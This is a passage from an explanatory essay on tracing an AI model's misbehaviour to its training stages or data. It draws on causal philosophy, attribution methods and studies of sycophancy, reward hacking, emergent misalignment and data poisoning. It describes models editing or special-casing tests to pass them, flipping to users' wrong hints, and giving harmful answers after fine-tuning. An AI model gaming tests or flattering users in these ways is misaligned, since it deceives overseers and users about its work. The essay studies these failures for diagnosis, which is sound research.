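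The main cause of the invented assistant's misalignment depends on which cases we compare. Suppose that its bad prior comes entirely from its pretraining corpus. The released assistant edits tests in 60% of sessions. A version with the same corpus but a sound reward does so in 6%, so the reward explains the difference between those two models. A version with the same flawed reward but a cleaner corpus does so in 10%, so the corpus explains that difference. Neither the reward nor the corpus explains why the released assistant edits tests in some sessions and not in others, because the same weights ran in all of them. That difference must come from the tasks, the instructions and permissions, or chance.

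All these answers are true of the same assistant. The company can't use any of them to work out what share of the 60% the reward produced, because each is about a difference between cases, and a share would have to be about a single case.

### Actual difference makers

Waters (2007), in *Causes that Make a Difference*, argues against Mill that comparison makes the choice of a cause objective. He asks why biologists cite genes and treat the rest of the cell as background, although both are necessary. In one of his examples, laboratory fruit flies have different eye colours. Many things could have changed their eye colour, such as the absence of a certain protein, but only one gene actually varied among them. Waters calls the gene an actual difference maker and the protein a potential one. Once we have chosen which flies to compare, our interests don't affect which is which.

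In *Is Actual Difference Making Actually Different?* (2009), Robert Northcott objects that our interests already influence which causes qualify when we choose the population. Waters had anticipated part of this objection and replied that choosing a population only specifies the effect we want to explain. Northcott thinks the choice also limits which values the causes can take. If every fly in the laboratory has the protein, the protein can't be an actual difference maker, however much its absence would matter.

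Lewontin's warning about populations applies here. If twenty firms build coding assistants from the same base model, pretraining can't be an actual difference maker among the assistants, whatever the corpus contained. If an auditor then reports that test editing "comes from fine-tuning", readers may conclude that the base model is harmless, though it might be why all twenty assistants edit tests at all. Waters is right that the differences within this group have objective causes, but the auditor still has to name the group, for the reason Northcott gives in his objection.

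### Stability and specificity

Other philosophers look for a main cause by asking how a cause works, not only whether it varies. James Woodward calls a causal relationship stable if it still holds when background conditions change. The invented assistant's flawed reward and bad prior each always make things worse, but each has an effect several times larger when the other is present. Stability therefore gives the company little reason to prefer either explanation.

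Write permission is a more stable cause, because none of the four versions can edit a test if the test folder is read-only, whatever their reward or prior. Stability would therefore favour deployment as the main cause. That answer is useful for preventing edits, but it doesn't explain why this assistant edits so many more tests than the others with the same permission.

In Waters's sense, a cause is specific if it can take many values and each produces a different value of the effect. A volume dial is specific in this way, unlike an on-off switch. DNA is a specific cause of RNA because its sequence can change in many ways, each producing a matching change in the RNA. Woodward also describes a second kind of specificity, which a cause has to the extent that it produces one effect and few others.

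The two kinds of specificity can point to different causes of the same misbehaviour. Suppose the assistant knows several ways to cheat on a test and mostly uses whichever was most common in its corpus. The corpus would then be a specific cause, in the first sense, of how the assistant cheats. But changing the corpus would change much else about the model, while a penalty for editing tests might change little besides test editing. The penalty would be more specific in the second sense, and probably the better fix.

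The cause that scientists name is often not the most specific one. Farrell (2025), in *Causal selection in context*, discusses phenylketonuria, a disease in which the body can't break down phenylalanine, a substance in food. The severity of the symptoms varies in fine degrees with how much phenylalanine a patient eats, but only irregularly with the patient's particular mutation. Diet is the more specific cause, and doctors treat the disease mainly by restricting it, yet they call the disease genetic. An environmental cause can also be as finely graded as a genetic one. In one series of experiments, tadpoles grew to different sizes as researchers gradually increased the threat from predators.

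Ross (2015) proposes in *Causal Control* that scientists choose causes of disease by the kind of control those causes give. On this view, people's interests determine the goal, but which cause serves that goal is an objective matter. Farrell replies that the two steps aren't independent, because researchers choose goals partly by what their existing methods can control. For example, a long tradition of research on genes encourages questions that can be answered by studying genes.

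AI developers may also tend to treat the factor they control as the main cause. A team that adjusts rewards every week will tend to ask what a different reward would have done, which is the comparison Ngo's measure is based on. A team that filters pretraining data could define an equally precise measure by counting documents. Both measures would be objective once chosen, but neither team would have shown that its own factor mattered more.

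### Broken rules

People also tend to name whatever broke a rule as the cause. Hitchcock and Knobe (2009), in *Cause and Norm*, describe an experiment about a receptionist's pens, which administrative assistants may take but professors may not. A professor and an assistant each take one, and later the receptionist has none left to write down an important message. On a scale from 1 to 7, people rated the statement that the professor caused the problem 5.2 on average, and the same statement about the assistant 2.8.

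This might just reflect blame, so Hitchcock and Knobe tested cases without any. In a study with 3,422 participants, one story described a machine that short-circuits if a black wire and a red wire touch the battery at the same time. Only the black wire is supposed to touch it. Nobody blames a wire, but people agreed more that the red wire caused the short circuit (4.9) than that the black one did (2.7). In another story, a doctor breaks hospital policy by approving a drug, and the patient recovers. People gave more causal credit to the doctor (3.9) than to the pharmacist who had properly approved the same request (2.5).

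Hitchcock and Knobe think this habit is useful because it directs attention to what is usually best to change. If we compensate for a broken rule by changing something that was working normally, we may cause new problems. For example, the invented company could respond to its flawed reward by locking every customer's test folder, but this would also stop coding agents from changing tests when they have good reason to, which is often.

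Suppose company policy requires the scoring program to reject edited tests but doesn't require anyone to filter public code. People will probably name the reward as the cause of the assistant's behaviour. If policy instead required filtering the code but not rejecting edited tests, they would probably name the corpus. The assistant would edit tests at the same rate in both cases. Company policy can therefore help to decide who should have acted differently, but not how much each fault contributed.

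What is normal can also be unclear. Hitchcock and Knobe believe that people combine what usually happens and what ought to happen into one judgement of what is normal. If most companies in an industry use rewards that an assistant can exploit, a flawed reward is common but still wrong, and investigators may reasonably disagree about whether to name it as the main cause.

Whether causation itself depends on norms is a separate question. McDonald (2024), in *Norms in Actual Causation*, accepts that experiments suggest norms influence people's judgements about causes, but argues that the experiments better support an account of causation without norms. Hitchcock and Knobe don't apply norms to every causal fact either. They think all causes have equal status in what they call the causal structure, which specifies what would happen under each possible change. The table of four rates for the invented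 assistant is part of that structure, and no company policy can change it.

Cost is another practical basis for choosing. Hitchcock and Knobe compare their view with Guido Calabresi's proposal that whoever could have avoided a harm at the least cost should count as having caused it. If the law then holds that person responsible, the people who can prevent harm most cheaply have a reason to do so. This is close to Ngo's measure, but it counts money instead of corrected scores. An advantage is that we can compare correcting 300 scores with removing 500 files and retraining, since both can be priced in dollars. But the "cause" of an old failure could change if computation became cheaper.

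### Questions that have an answer

Someone who asks for the main cause of a failure can get a definite answer by specifying a comparison, a set of feasible changes or a standard of conduct. The answers needn't agree, even for a single assistant:

| Question about the invented assistant | What the question specifies | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| Why does it edit more tests than the version with the same reward and a cleaner corpus? | A comparison | The corpus |
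| If the company can repair either the reward or the corpus, which repair lowers the rate more? | Feasible changes | The reward |
| Who broke the rule against giving the assistant write access to tests? | A standard of conduct | The team that deployed it |

Ngo's proposal fits the second row. The company can ask how many scores it would have had to correct before the end of reinforcement learning to bring the rate down to 6%. In the invented case, the answer is 300. The company's only mistake would be to conclude from this number alone that the reward contributed more than the corpus.

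Specifying a comparison doesn't always identify a single cause. The version with neither fault differs from the released assistant in both reward and corpus, and most of the difference between them depends on the two faults occurring together. Both faults therefore explain the difference, and the comparison gives no reason to rank them. Two rival companies' assistants will usually differ in corpus, reward, network design and permissions, so comparing them raises the same problem with more possible causes.

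The question is still ill-posed if someone asks for the main cause of one model's behaviour without specifying anything else, or asks what share of the behaviour pretraining or the reward produced when the two interact. More information about the training wouldn't settle either question, because people who agreed on every rate in the table could still give different answers.

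## Can the effect of a training stage be measured?

The four rates for the invented coding assistant would answer most of the company's practical questions, but a real company wouldn't have them at the start. The obvious way to measure them is to retrain the model with one thing changed, which can take months of computation if the change is to pretraining. Zhang and colleagues propose a way to estimate one stage's contribution without retraining.

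### The effect of skipping a stage

Let *S* be the set of updates that make up a stage, let θ be the final weights, and let θ(0ₛ) be the weights the model would have ended up with if its developers had skipped the updates in *S* and carried out all the others. The effect of the stage on a test example *x* is

$$\tau_S = \gamma(x,\theta) - \gamma(x,\theta(0_S))$$

where γ measures whatever behaviour the investigator cares about. In the experiments, it is the logarithm of the probability that the model gives to a particular answer. For the February bug, *x* could be the repair task and γ the log-probability that the assistant edits the test. A positive effect would mean that the stage made the edit more likely.

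The company can measure the first term directly, because it has the final model. The second term describes a model that nobody has trained, so the company has to estimate it.

### How the estimate works

The estimate starts with a single update, number *t*. Immediately afterwards, the difference between the real model and one that skipped the update is just the update itself, which the training records contain:

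$$w_{t+1} = \theta_{t+1} - \theta_t$$

From then on, both models would see the same training data, but they would learn slightly different things from it because their weights differ. In the simplest kind of training, each later update *k* changes the difference to approximately

$$w_{k+1} \approx (I - \eta_k H_k)\,w_k$$

Here *I* is the identity matrix, which leaves the difference unchanged, and η is the learning rate, which sets the size of each update. *H* is the Hessian, a matrix describing how an update's correction depends on the current weights. The full method also accounts for momentum, which carries part of each update into the next, and weight decay, which steadily shrinks the weights.

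After the last update, *K*, the method multiplies the remaining difference by the sensitivity of the behaviour to each weight. It then adds up the results for every update in the stage:

$$\hat\tau_S = \sum_{t \in S} \nabla\gamma(x,\theta)\cdot w_K^{(t)}$$

This sum is the accountability attribution score, or AA-Score. In an invented example, a model has only one weight. The update being measured raises the weight by 0.10, and each of the next two updates removes a fifth of the remaining difference, leaving 0.064. If γ rises by 5 for each unit increase in the weight, the update's estimated effect is 5 × 0.064, or 0.32.

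The remaining difference doesn't depend on the test example, so an investigator can calculate it once and reuse it to ask about test editing, false reports or anything else.

Each step of the calculation treats a curve as a straight line, which is accurate only while the real and imagined models stay close together. Zhang and colleagues prove an upper limit on the error. This limit grows with the square of the total size of the skipped updates and can grow exponentially with the number of updates that follow. The method is therefore most trustworthy for short, late stages and has the weakest guarantee for pretraining, which is long and comes first.

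### Checking the estimates by retraining

The first experiments used small networks that recognise handwritten digits. The researchers trained one on 100 images that included only one 4, which they inserted at step 30. That step got the highest score for recognising the same 4, and it also had a strong positive effect on other 4s. Its effect on a 9, which looks a little like a 4, was slightly negative. In another run, they mislabelled 500 of 10,000 images, and the updates that used those images got negative scores.

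The researchers then looked for the source of spurious correlations, which are patterns that help a model in training without being relevant to its task. An image model learning to recognise blond hair in photographs of celebrities could use a person's gender as a clue. The researchers divided its training into ten stages and scored each one by its effect on predicting gender. Retraining the model without the two highest-scoring stages lowered the log-likelihood of the gender label by 0.113, while retraining it without the lowest-scoring stage raised it by 0.086. They found the same pattern when they fine-tuned Gemma 3, a language model, to detect toxic comments, a task in which it could rely on religious words such as "Christian".

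For a more systematic check, they trained models in three stages with different data, then retrained them leaving out one stage at a time. They compared the real effects with the estimates across random test examples. The table gives the correlations, where 1 is a perfect match.

| Task | Model | Stage 1 | Stage 2 | Stage 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blond hair in photographs | ResNet-18 | 0.55 | 0.70 | 0.84 |
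| Toxic comments | Gemma 3 | 0.86 | 0.98 | 0.97 |
| Enlarged hearts in X-rays | DenseNet-121 | 0.93 | 0.98 | 0.74 |

On handwritten digits, the average was about 0.95. The photograph model fits the prediction that late stages are easier to estimate, but the X-ray model doesn't. The X-ray result doesn't contradict the theory, which limits only the worst possible error.

A high correlation means that the estimates rise and fall with the real effects, but they may still be the wrong size. Suppose every estimate were half the true effect for one stage and twice the true effect for another. Both correlations would be perfect, but comparing the scores could easily give the wrong answer about which stage mattered more. The ten-stage experiments give some reassurance, since retraining moved the results in the predicted direction, but they don't test the sizes either.

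The stages in the table were also much smaller than those in the dispute over the February bug. For instance, each stage of the X-ray model's training was two passes over 1,000 images. All three models in the table had already been pretrained before the experiment, and the researchers never tested a version without pretraining.

The method also slows training, which is another obstacle to using it on a large assistant. Recording every update made training five to six times slower for one image model, but only 10 to 20% slower when the researchers fine-tuned a small set of weights added to a language model. Zhang and colleagues describe using the method on large-scale models as an open question.

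### Interaction and misaligned goals

A stage's effect as defined can reveal an interaction, but the estimate of that effect can't. Suppose that the invented assistant's flawed reward and bad prior each came from a set of updates, and that skipping a set would have the same result as repairing the fault it caused. Skipping the first set would lower the rate of test editing by 54 percentage points, skipping the second would lower it by 50, and skipping both would lower it by 58. Since the separate reductions add up to 104 points rather than 58, the company could infer that the two faults interact.

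However, the AA-Score for both sets together is always the sum of their separate scores. Even if the separate scores were exactly right, their sum would be 104 points. In the second invented case, where either fault alone was enough, both separate scores would be zero, so their sum would also be zero, although the true effect is 58 points.

The separate scores do include interactions in a sense. The calculation follows an update's effect through the training that actually took place, so an early update can get a high score because a later reward strengthened what it taught. But the score is a single number, so it doesn't show how much depended on the later reward. To find out, the company would have to retrain the model without each set in turn, and then without both.

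The researchers have tested the method only on classifiers. Some of these models used gender to judge hair colour and others learned from wrong labels, but none pursued a goal that its developers hadn't intended. The experiments also didn't include reinforcement learning. The estimate assumes that skipping an early stage would leave the later training data unchanged, but in reinforcement learning that data includes the model's own answers, which would change too.

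### What should replace a missing stage?

The definition would have a problem even if retraining were perfect. Without pretraining, the coding assistant would be close to a random network that can't use a file editor, so its rate of test editing would be 0%. The definition would therefore attribute all 60 points to pretraining. But it would also attribute to pretraining every bug the assistant has fixed, and almost everything else a language model does, so a company couldn't use it to find out whether its corpus was at fault.

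Later stages have a milder version of the same problem. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a guide to reinforcement learning for language models, says that a base model knows a great deal but can do almost nothing with it on command, and that each stage can do its job only because the one before it did. If a behaviour needs all the stages, skipping any one of them removes it, so measuring a stage's effect by skipping it would attribute the whole behaviour to each stage.

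A company can also replace a stage instead of skipping it. The "good prior" in the invented example is such a replacement, since that version of the assistant went through pretraining too. But the measured effect depends on the replacement chosen. *Six misconceptions about large language models* (2026) argues that there is no value-neutral model to go back to, because any pretraining data reflects norms, omissions and biases in how people collected it. If the company removes only the loosened tests from its corpus, it measures the effect of those tests. Replacing public code with textbooks measures a different effect and will probably give a different number.

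In *Similar Models Learn Differently*, Lu, Tang and Cavallaro (2026) ran a replacement experiment on a small part of pretraining. They made six copies of a partly trained model with about a billion weights, then trained each copy on another 500 million tokens (words or word fragments), about 1% of the amount the model had already been trained on. One copy got ordinary web text. Another got safety text, made up of harmful requests, unsafe draft answers and critiques of those answers. The other four were trained on different types of text, one each on filtered web text, writing about norms, mathematics and synthetic educational text.

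All six copies then went through the same supervised fine-tuning, which taught them, among other things, to refuse harmful requests. They then scored within about one percentage point of each other on refusal, instruction-following and general ability. The researchers next applied direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a model on pairs of answers to favour the preferred one. DPO made the models refuse harmful requests less often, but by different amounts. The web-text model's refusal rate fell by 32.2 percentage points and the safety-text model's by 24.0. The researchers also used reinforcement learning to train these two models to find greatest common divisors, a task unrelated to refusal. The safety-text model's refusal rate again fell less, this time by a wide margin.

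The safety text therefore preserved about 8 more points of refusal through DPO than web text did. The choice of baseline hardly mattered in this experiment, since the other four texts gave little or no protection. Safety text that came earlier in pretraining didn't have the same effect. The effect also nearly disappeared when the added text was a much smaller fraction of what the model had already been trained on, so it may be weak in models that developers train for much longer.

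### Testing a copy from each stage

Investigators can avoid imaginary models by testing real ones. Developers usually save a copy of the model, called a checkpoint, at the end of each stage. If γ₀ is the behaviour at the start and γₙ the behaviour after the last of *n* stages, then

$$\gamma_n - \gamma_0 = \sum_{i=1}^{n} (\gamma_i - \gamma_{i-1})$$

so the changes from one checkpoint to the next always add up to the total. For the last stage, this method gives the same answer as the skipping definition, because skipping the last stage just leaves the previous checkpoint. The two can differ for earlier stages, whose effects later training may strengthen or erase.

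The changes add up because the method assigns any interaction between stages to the later one. In the experiment with safety text, the web-text model's refusals fell by 32 points during DPO, and anyone who tested its checkpoints would attribute the whole loss to DPO. The refusals did disappear during that stage, but the same DPO would have removed only 24 points if pretraining had ended with different text. Before DPO, the usual tests didn't reveal that the two models would respond differently.

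### A study of models that give in to hints

In *How Does Alignment Tuning Shape Representations of Sycophancy and Related Cue-Induced Biases* (July 2026), Gupta, Zhang and colleagues used checkpoints to look for the source of sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with its user. They gave models multiple-choice questions with and without a misleading cue. The seven kinds of cue included a user who says "I think the answer is C" when it isn't, examples with wrong answers, and a fake earlier reply from the model. A model "flipped" if it answered correctly without the cue but chose the cue's wrong option with it, and "resisted" if it answered correctly both times.

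The researchers compared the base models of five families with the finished assistants that developers had made from them.

| Model | Base: flipped | Base: resisted | Assistant: flipped | Assistant: resisted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 11 | 3,162 | 5,953 | 6,733 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 62 | 3,925 | 5,222 | 11,236 |
| Mistral-7B | 95 | 1,342 | 5,626 | 5,664 |
| OLMo-2-7B | 280 | 3,427 | 7,146 | 3,900 |
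| Qwen2.5-7B | 5,580 | 4,668 | 3,677 | 11,906 |

Four of the five base models almost never flipped. Qwen's base model flipped more often than its assistant, possibly because its pretraining already contained traces of an assistant's habits. Its developers had used earlier Qwen assistants to filter the pretraining data and write some of it. The researchers couldn't test this explanation.

A cue might still affect a base model's activations, the numbers it computes as it reads a prompt, without changing its answer, so the researchers examined those too. They gave the base model the prompts on which the assistant had flipped or resisted and tried to tell the two groups apart from its activations. They scored this on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Some questions may be harder than others, so they repeated the test without the cues and looked at how much the cues added to the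 score.

In the four base models that rarely flipped, the cues added between 0.01 and 0.09. In the assistants, the corresponding signal was 0.20 to 0.31 above chance. The comparison isn't quite fair, because the base models were measured against a control for difficult questions and the assistants only against chance. One kind of cue did have a clear effect in the base models. When a user suggested an answer outright, the cue added 0.17.

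The developers of OLMo-2 published a checkpoint from every training stage, so the researchers could also look for when the behaviour appeared. The base model flipped on 5.3% of the questions it could otherwise answer. After supervised fine-tuning, it flipped on 57.7%. By then, the internal signal was almost as strong as in the final model. The researchers concluded that "alignment tuning", their term for all the training after pretraining, largely shapes this weakness.

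### First visible in fine-tuning

Three months later, Gupta, Zhang and Jin (2026) reported results in *Many Biases, One Circuit* that complicate this conclusion. Many base models can barely answer questions in chat format. A model can flip only on a question it would otherwise get right, so a base model tested this way has few chances to flip. In the July study, every base model received the same prompts as its assistant, presumably in chat format.

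In the October study, the researchers tested both kinds of model in both formats. The percentages are for questions that the base model and the assistant both answered correctly without a cue.

| Model | Base, chat | Assistant, chat | Base, plain text | Assistant, plain text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.0% | 47.5% | 75.1% | 58.4% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 2.0% | 37.3% | 70.5% | 25.1% |
| OLMo-2-7B | 19.4% | 77.4% | 33.1% | 43.0% |
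| Qwen2.5-7B | 45.9% | 14.5% | 50.8% | 19.3% |

In chat format, fine-tuning seems to make Llama and Gemma give in to cues, but in plain text their base models gave in more often than the fine-tuned assistants did. OLMo-2 is the only model here whose rate rose in both formats, and its rise in plain text was much smaller and not statistically significant when the researchers scored its written answers. Much of the jump that the July study found in OLMo-2 may therefore reflect the model learning to answer in a chat, where a tendency it already had could appear.

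An experiment with the Llama base model supports this reading. Gupta and colleagues fine-tuned it on about 200 ordinary assistant conversations without misleading cues. They then tested it on questions chosen because a finished assistant had flipped on them, and it gave the wrong answer the cue suggested 86 to 94% of the time. A model given full supervised fine-tuning on 939,000 examples did so 80% of the time. Even fine-tuning on 200 examples about code had a similar effect.

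The researchers also found that a few attention heads, the parts of a network that move information from one place in the text to another, caused most of the flips. Resetting eight heads to their state without the cue reversed 69 to 92% of flips in three assistants. When the researchers copied the base model's weights for a few such heads into an assistant, it flipped about as often as before, so fine-tuning doesn't seem to have built the tendency into those heads. But the heads matter much less when a model writes a free-form answer, so this explanation may apply mainly to multiple-choice tests.

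Training after pretraining still makes a difference. Meta's Llama assistant and another assistant, Tulu 3, come from the same base model, but a cue raises the probability of the wrong answer by 15 to 16 percentage points less in Meta's assistant. In Tulu 3 and OLMo-2, the final stage of reinforcement learning increased the effect of cues in 12 of 13 comparisons, usually by a few points.

In these models, the tendency seems to originate in pretraining, even though it first became visible in chat after supervised fine-tuning. Comparing checkpoints can show at which stage a behaviour appears under a given test. To find out whether that stage is the only cause, researchers have to run it from different starting points, as Lu and colleagues did.

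### Tracing behaviour to training examples

Other methods estimate the effect of individual training examples instead of whole stages. DVEmb, which Wang and colleagues published in 2025, estimates how the final model would differ if its developers had left out one example. Like the AA-Score, it follows the effect of that change through later updates. Zhang and colleagues added up DVEmb's estimates for all the examples in a stage and compared the totals with the results of retraining. DVEmb did about as well as their own AA-Score on handwritten digits but worse on most of the harder tasks. For the third stage of the photograph model, its correlation was 0.42, compared with 0.84 for the AA-Score. They attribute the difference to DVEmb's simpler assumptions about how training works.

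Tracing individual examples is more useful when harmful data is scattered. Zhang and colleagues trained an image classifier on data that included poisoned images, which teach a model to give an attacker's chosen label whenever it sees a hidden trigger. The AA-Score clearly identified the poisoned batches when the poisoned images were in batches of their own, but it couldn't separate harmful batches from harmless ones when every batch contained a few. Zhang and colleagues recommend attribution to individual examples when the data is mixed like this. The loosened tests in the coding assistant's corpus would probably be scattered in the same way.

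Leaving out one example at a time has the same weakness as the simple counterfactual test. If thousands of examples teach the same habit, each gets a score near zero. Some methods instead use the Shapley value to divide the credit among examples.

Sometimes there may be no bad examples to find. In the October experiment, a perfect tracing method would have linked the flips in chat to the 200 ordinary conversations, none of which contained a misleading cue or rewarded agreement. Removing them wouldn't have helped, because the researchers got much the same result with each of three different random sets of 200.

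## Do the same rewards or data always produce the same behaviour?

A model's rewards and training data don't fully determine how it behaves, so the company with the February bug may not be able to find the fault just by inspecting them. Researchers have tested this by keeping one part of the training fixed and changing another. They have trained models on good examples and got bad behaviour, and they have found that the same bad examples can do a great deal of harm or very little.

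### More cheating from honest answers

In *Training a Reward Hacker Despite Perfect Labels*, Azarbal, Gillioz and Turner (2025) tried to make a model cheat by training it on answers that contained no cheating. Their experiment is relevant when a released model cheats on coding tasks, because people often assume that a faulty reward encouraged similar cheating in training.

Researchers gave GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, coding problems with test cases, one of which was wrong. One problem asked for a function that finds the smallest of three numbers, and a test claimed that the smallest of 10, 20 and 0 was 20. A program can pass such a test only by special-casing, which means returning the wrong answer for that particular input.

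To collect examples, the researchers told the model to pass the tests even if it had to special-case them, and warned that it would get no reward otherwise. It cheated 28% of the time. They drew ten answers to each problem, had another language model throw out the ones that cheated, and checked the rest by hand, finding two or three more that cheated. This left 146 examples, each with reasoning followed by an honest program.

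The researchers then trained two copies of GPT-4o-mini on the same answers from these examples, keeping the instruction in the prompt for one copy and deleting it for the other. On new problems of the same kind, the copy trained with the instruction cheated less than the original model, while the copy trained without it cheated significantly more. Training on honest answers without the instruction produced nearly as much cheating as ordinary training on answers that all cheated. A reader objected to this last comparison because the ordinary training kept the instruction, and a model trained that way may learn to cheat only when told to.

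Training other OpenAI models on GPT-4o-mini's honest answers also affected them differently. When the researchers deleted the instruction, GPT-4o cheated more after training than before, while GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1-mini, which had often cheated before training, cheated less. But in every model, deleting the instruction led to more cheating than keeping it. One possible explanation is that the examples teach a model both to think about cheating and to decide against it. The first lesson would have more effect on a model that seldom thinks about cheating, and the second on a model that often cheats.

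The strongest objection to calling the labels "perfect" is that only the answers were clean. The model mentioned the test cases in half of the reasoning passages, stated an intention to pass them in 32%, and noted that a test was wrong in 20%. In the problem about the smallest number, it considered adding a workaround for the wrong test before it wrote a correct program. Such reasoning is a natural response to an instruction to pass the tests by any means, but once the researchers deleted that instruction, the same text showed a model thinking about workarounds that nobody had mentioned. Some of these examples were bad by the stricter of Rohin Shah's two standards for good feedback, under which a system's reasons also count.

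Turner sees the result as support for his view that reward strengthens whatever computations led to it. A reader of the post pointed out that the experiment tests something narrower. Training on a written line of reasoning will make similar writing more likely, but it doesn't necessarily strengthen the hidden computation that first produced the writing.

Training on the programs without the reasoning would help show how much the reasoning contributed. One reader predicted that most of the extra cheating would disappear without it, and Azarbal agreed that the test would be valuable. Some of the effect might instead come from subliminal learning, in which a model picks up a trait from a closely related model's text even though the text is unrelated to the trait. This probably isn't the whole explanation, because deleting the instruction also increased cheating in the other models. But subliminal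 learning could explain why the effect was strongest in GPT-4o-mini, which had written the examples.

The experiment used supervised fine-tuning on one kind of coding problem, and the researchers think this mechanism is almost certainly not why released models cheat. But the experiment shows that a model can learn to cheat more without any training that favoured a cheating answer, so an investigator can't infer a faulty reward from the cheating alone.

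### Good advice in the wrong context

In *Aligned Data Can Induce Misalignment via Context Confusion* (September 2026), Bakman, Yaldiz and colleagues fine-tuned four models on advice that was good in its own setting, then asked them about settings where the same advice would be bad. The training examples were simple questions and answers, so hidden flaws in the reasoning can't explain the results.

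One set of 1,000 examples encouraged people to keep or share data where this is useful, as with scientific research and open-source code. The matching test questions were about private data, such as a mobile app's records of its users. Another set was about choosing farm animals by sex for breeding, and its test questions were about equal treatment of men and women. The last set accurately described dangerous acts, such as animals jumping from high cliffs in a documentary, and its test questions were about people's physical safety. A language model scored the answers. The table gives the percentage of answers it judged misaligned before and after training on the matching set.

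| Model | Gender equality | Privacy | Physical safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 0.6 → 34.4 | 1.0 → 11.9 | 6.9 → 18.3 |
| Qwen3-8B | 1.6 → 29.2 | 0.2 → 15.3 | 6.3 → 17.0 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 3.0 → 43.6 | 2.4 → 31.2 | 25.8 → 31.4 |
| Llama-3-8B | 3.4 → 51.1 | 2.2 → 28.2 | 20.9 → 27.2 |

The size of the effect depended on the model as well as the data. The examples about sharing research data raised Qwen3-4B's rate on privacy by 11 percentage points and Llama-3.2-3B's by 29.

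Each set did most of its damage in the area it covered. On eight general questions that researchers often use to detect broad misalignment, no model gave misaligned answers more than 2% of the time, so an investigator who used only general tests would probably have missed the problem. Some training even lowered the rate in other areas. Llama-3-8B's rate on physical safety fell from 20.9% to 11.7% after the examples about animal breeding, and to 10.4% after those about sharing data.

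Bakman and colleagues think the advice spreads because the training and test questions have a similar structure, so the network represents them with similar patterns of activation. An update that changes its response to one kind of question then also changes its response to the other. To test this, they subtracted the average pattern for the test questions from the activations for the training questions during fine-tuning. This substantially reduced misalignment in most cases, although the models learned the training answers slightly less well. Shared vocabulary also contributed, but rewording the test questions reduced the effect without eliminating it.

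Checking the examples one at a time wouldn't have prevented the failure. The researchers had already removed the few examples, generally less than 1%, that a language model classified as misaligned. As in the always-A experiment, the problem was what the data left out. Adding as many as 4,000 general safety examples didn't reliably reduce the privacy failures, but adding 50 good answers about privacy brought them down to their original level. To use this fix, a developer would have to know in advance that privacy was at risk.

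The researchers designed their test questions to resemble the training questions, so these rates don't indicate how often ordinary fine-tuning has this effect. They also tried Dolly, an existing public dataset, and picked 391 examples that involve choosing between options. One example asks which vehicles to avoid if you don't want a flat tyre. The matching test question asks which job applicants to avoid if you don't want an unreliable employee, and lists groups such as older, disabled and immigrant applicants. Training on the selected examples increased unfair answers more than training on 391 random Dolly examples did. This shows that real data contains examples that can have this effect, but it doesn't show that a developer would often collect so many of them without contrasting ones.

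### Insecure code and the reason for asking

Flawed data doesn't have a fixed effect either. The best-known evidence is a 2025 experiment by Jan Betley and others, which *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) revisits. In the original experiment, researchers fine-tuned models to answer ordinary coding requests with insecure code that users hadn't asked for and weren't warned about. Afterwards, the models also praised Nazis, lied about facts and gave dangerous medical advice. Researchers call it emergent misalignment when training on a narrow fault leads to much broader misbehaviour.

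Models trained on secure code didn't become broadly misaligned, so practice at coding wasn't the cause. Betley's team also kept the insecure code but edited the users' messages to say they wanted it for educational purposes. Models trained on this version didn't become broadly misaligned in the original tests, though someone who inspected only the code would have expected the same result as before.

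The choice of model mattered too. According to *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025), the original effect was strongest in GPT-4o and Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct.

Inductive bias may explain why the effect is so broad. *Follow the Gradient* (2026) summarises work by Wang and colleagues, who argue that a general tendency to misbehave fits the insecure code better and more stably than a tendency limited to code. They also found that the general tendency has more influence on the kind of text used in pretraining. If they are right, the insecure code introduces the fault, but a bias that comes partly from pretraining determines how far it spreads.

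*Inoculation Prompting* (Tan, Woodruff and colleagues, 2025) explains the educational version by how surprising the answers are. Insecure code is surprising if the user wanted a working program, so training has to change the model a lot to make it likely. If the prompt already makes insecure code likely, a smaller change is enough.

They first demonstrated this with two harmless habits. They trained GPT-4.1 on correct answers to mathematics problems, all written in Spanish and in capital letters, and the model learned both habits. When they put "You always speak in Spanish" before every training example and left the answers unchanged, the model almost never used Spanish on new questions without that sentence, though it still often used capitals. When the added sentence was about capitals instead, the model seldom used capitals but still often used Spanish.

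For the insecure code, researchers compared four additions to the training prompt. Broad misalignment fell sharply when the prompt called the model "a malicious, evil assistant" or said that its code often had subtle errors. A very similar prompt that didn't mention errors had no such effect, and neither did a meaningless marker, so the content of the prompt mattered, not just the presence of extra text. Models trained with the two effective prompts still wrote insecure code when the prompts were absent.

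Harmless training answers can also cause misalignment. Tan and colleagues trained models to express unusual tastes, such as a liking for out-of-tune recorder solos, and these models became somewhat misaligned. Models trained to express popular tastes didn't. The prompt about an evil assistant reduced this misalignment as well, which suggests that the models had associated odd tastes with bad intentions. This is an interpretation, since the examples contain nothing malicious.

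### Misalignment that standard tests miss

Dubiński and colleagues found that the educational version was less successful than it had seemed, because the users' explanation restricted the misbehaviour to particular contexts without removing it. They trained GPT-4.1 on this version and then added details from the training prompts to the test questions, such as a statement that the task was for educational purposes. With these details added, the model showed significant misalignment.

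Mixing ordinary conversations into the insecure code had a similar result. The researchers trained GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 on various mixtures, then asked general questions with and without an instruction to write the answer as a text string in the programming language Python. The instruction was harmless but resembled the format of the insecure code.

| Model and share of insecure code | Misaligned without the instruction | Misaligned with the instruction |
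|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, 20% | below 0.4% | 22.3% |
| GPT-4o, 90% | below 0.4% | 25.0% |
| GPT-4.1, 20% | below 2.1% | 31.2% |
| GPT-4.1, 90% | below 2.1% | 43.3% |

The two rates in each row come from the same weights under different instructions, so the deployment context explains the difference between them. But the overall rate with the instruction also rose as the share of insecure code increased, so the data mattered too. A company that tested these models without the instruction could have concluded that even 90% insecure code was nearly harmless.

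More bad data didn't always lead to more misaligned answers on individual questions. When the researchers asked GPT-4o what it would wish for if it had one wish, the rate of misaligned answers was sometimes lower with a larger share of insecure code. They trained six models at several of the mixtures to make sure that chance didn't explain such reversals. This is a problem for any method that assigns each bad example a fixed amount of blame, because whether one more example is harmful or helpful can depend on the mixture.

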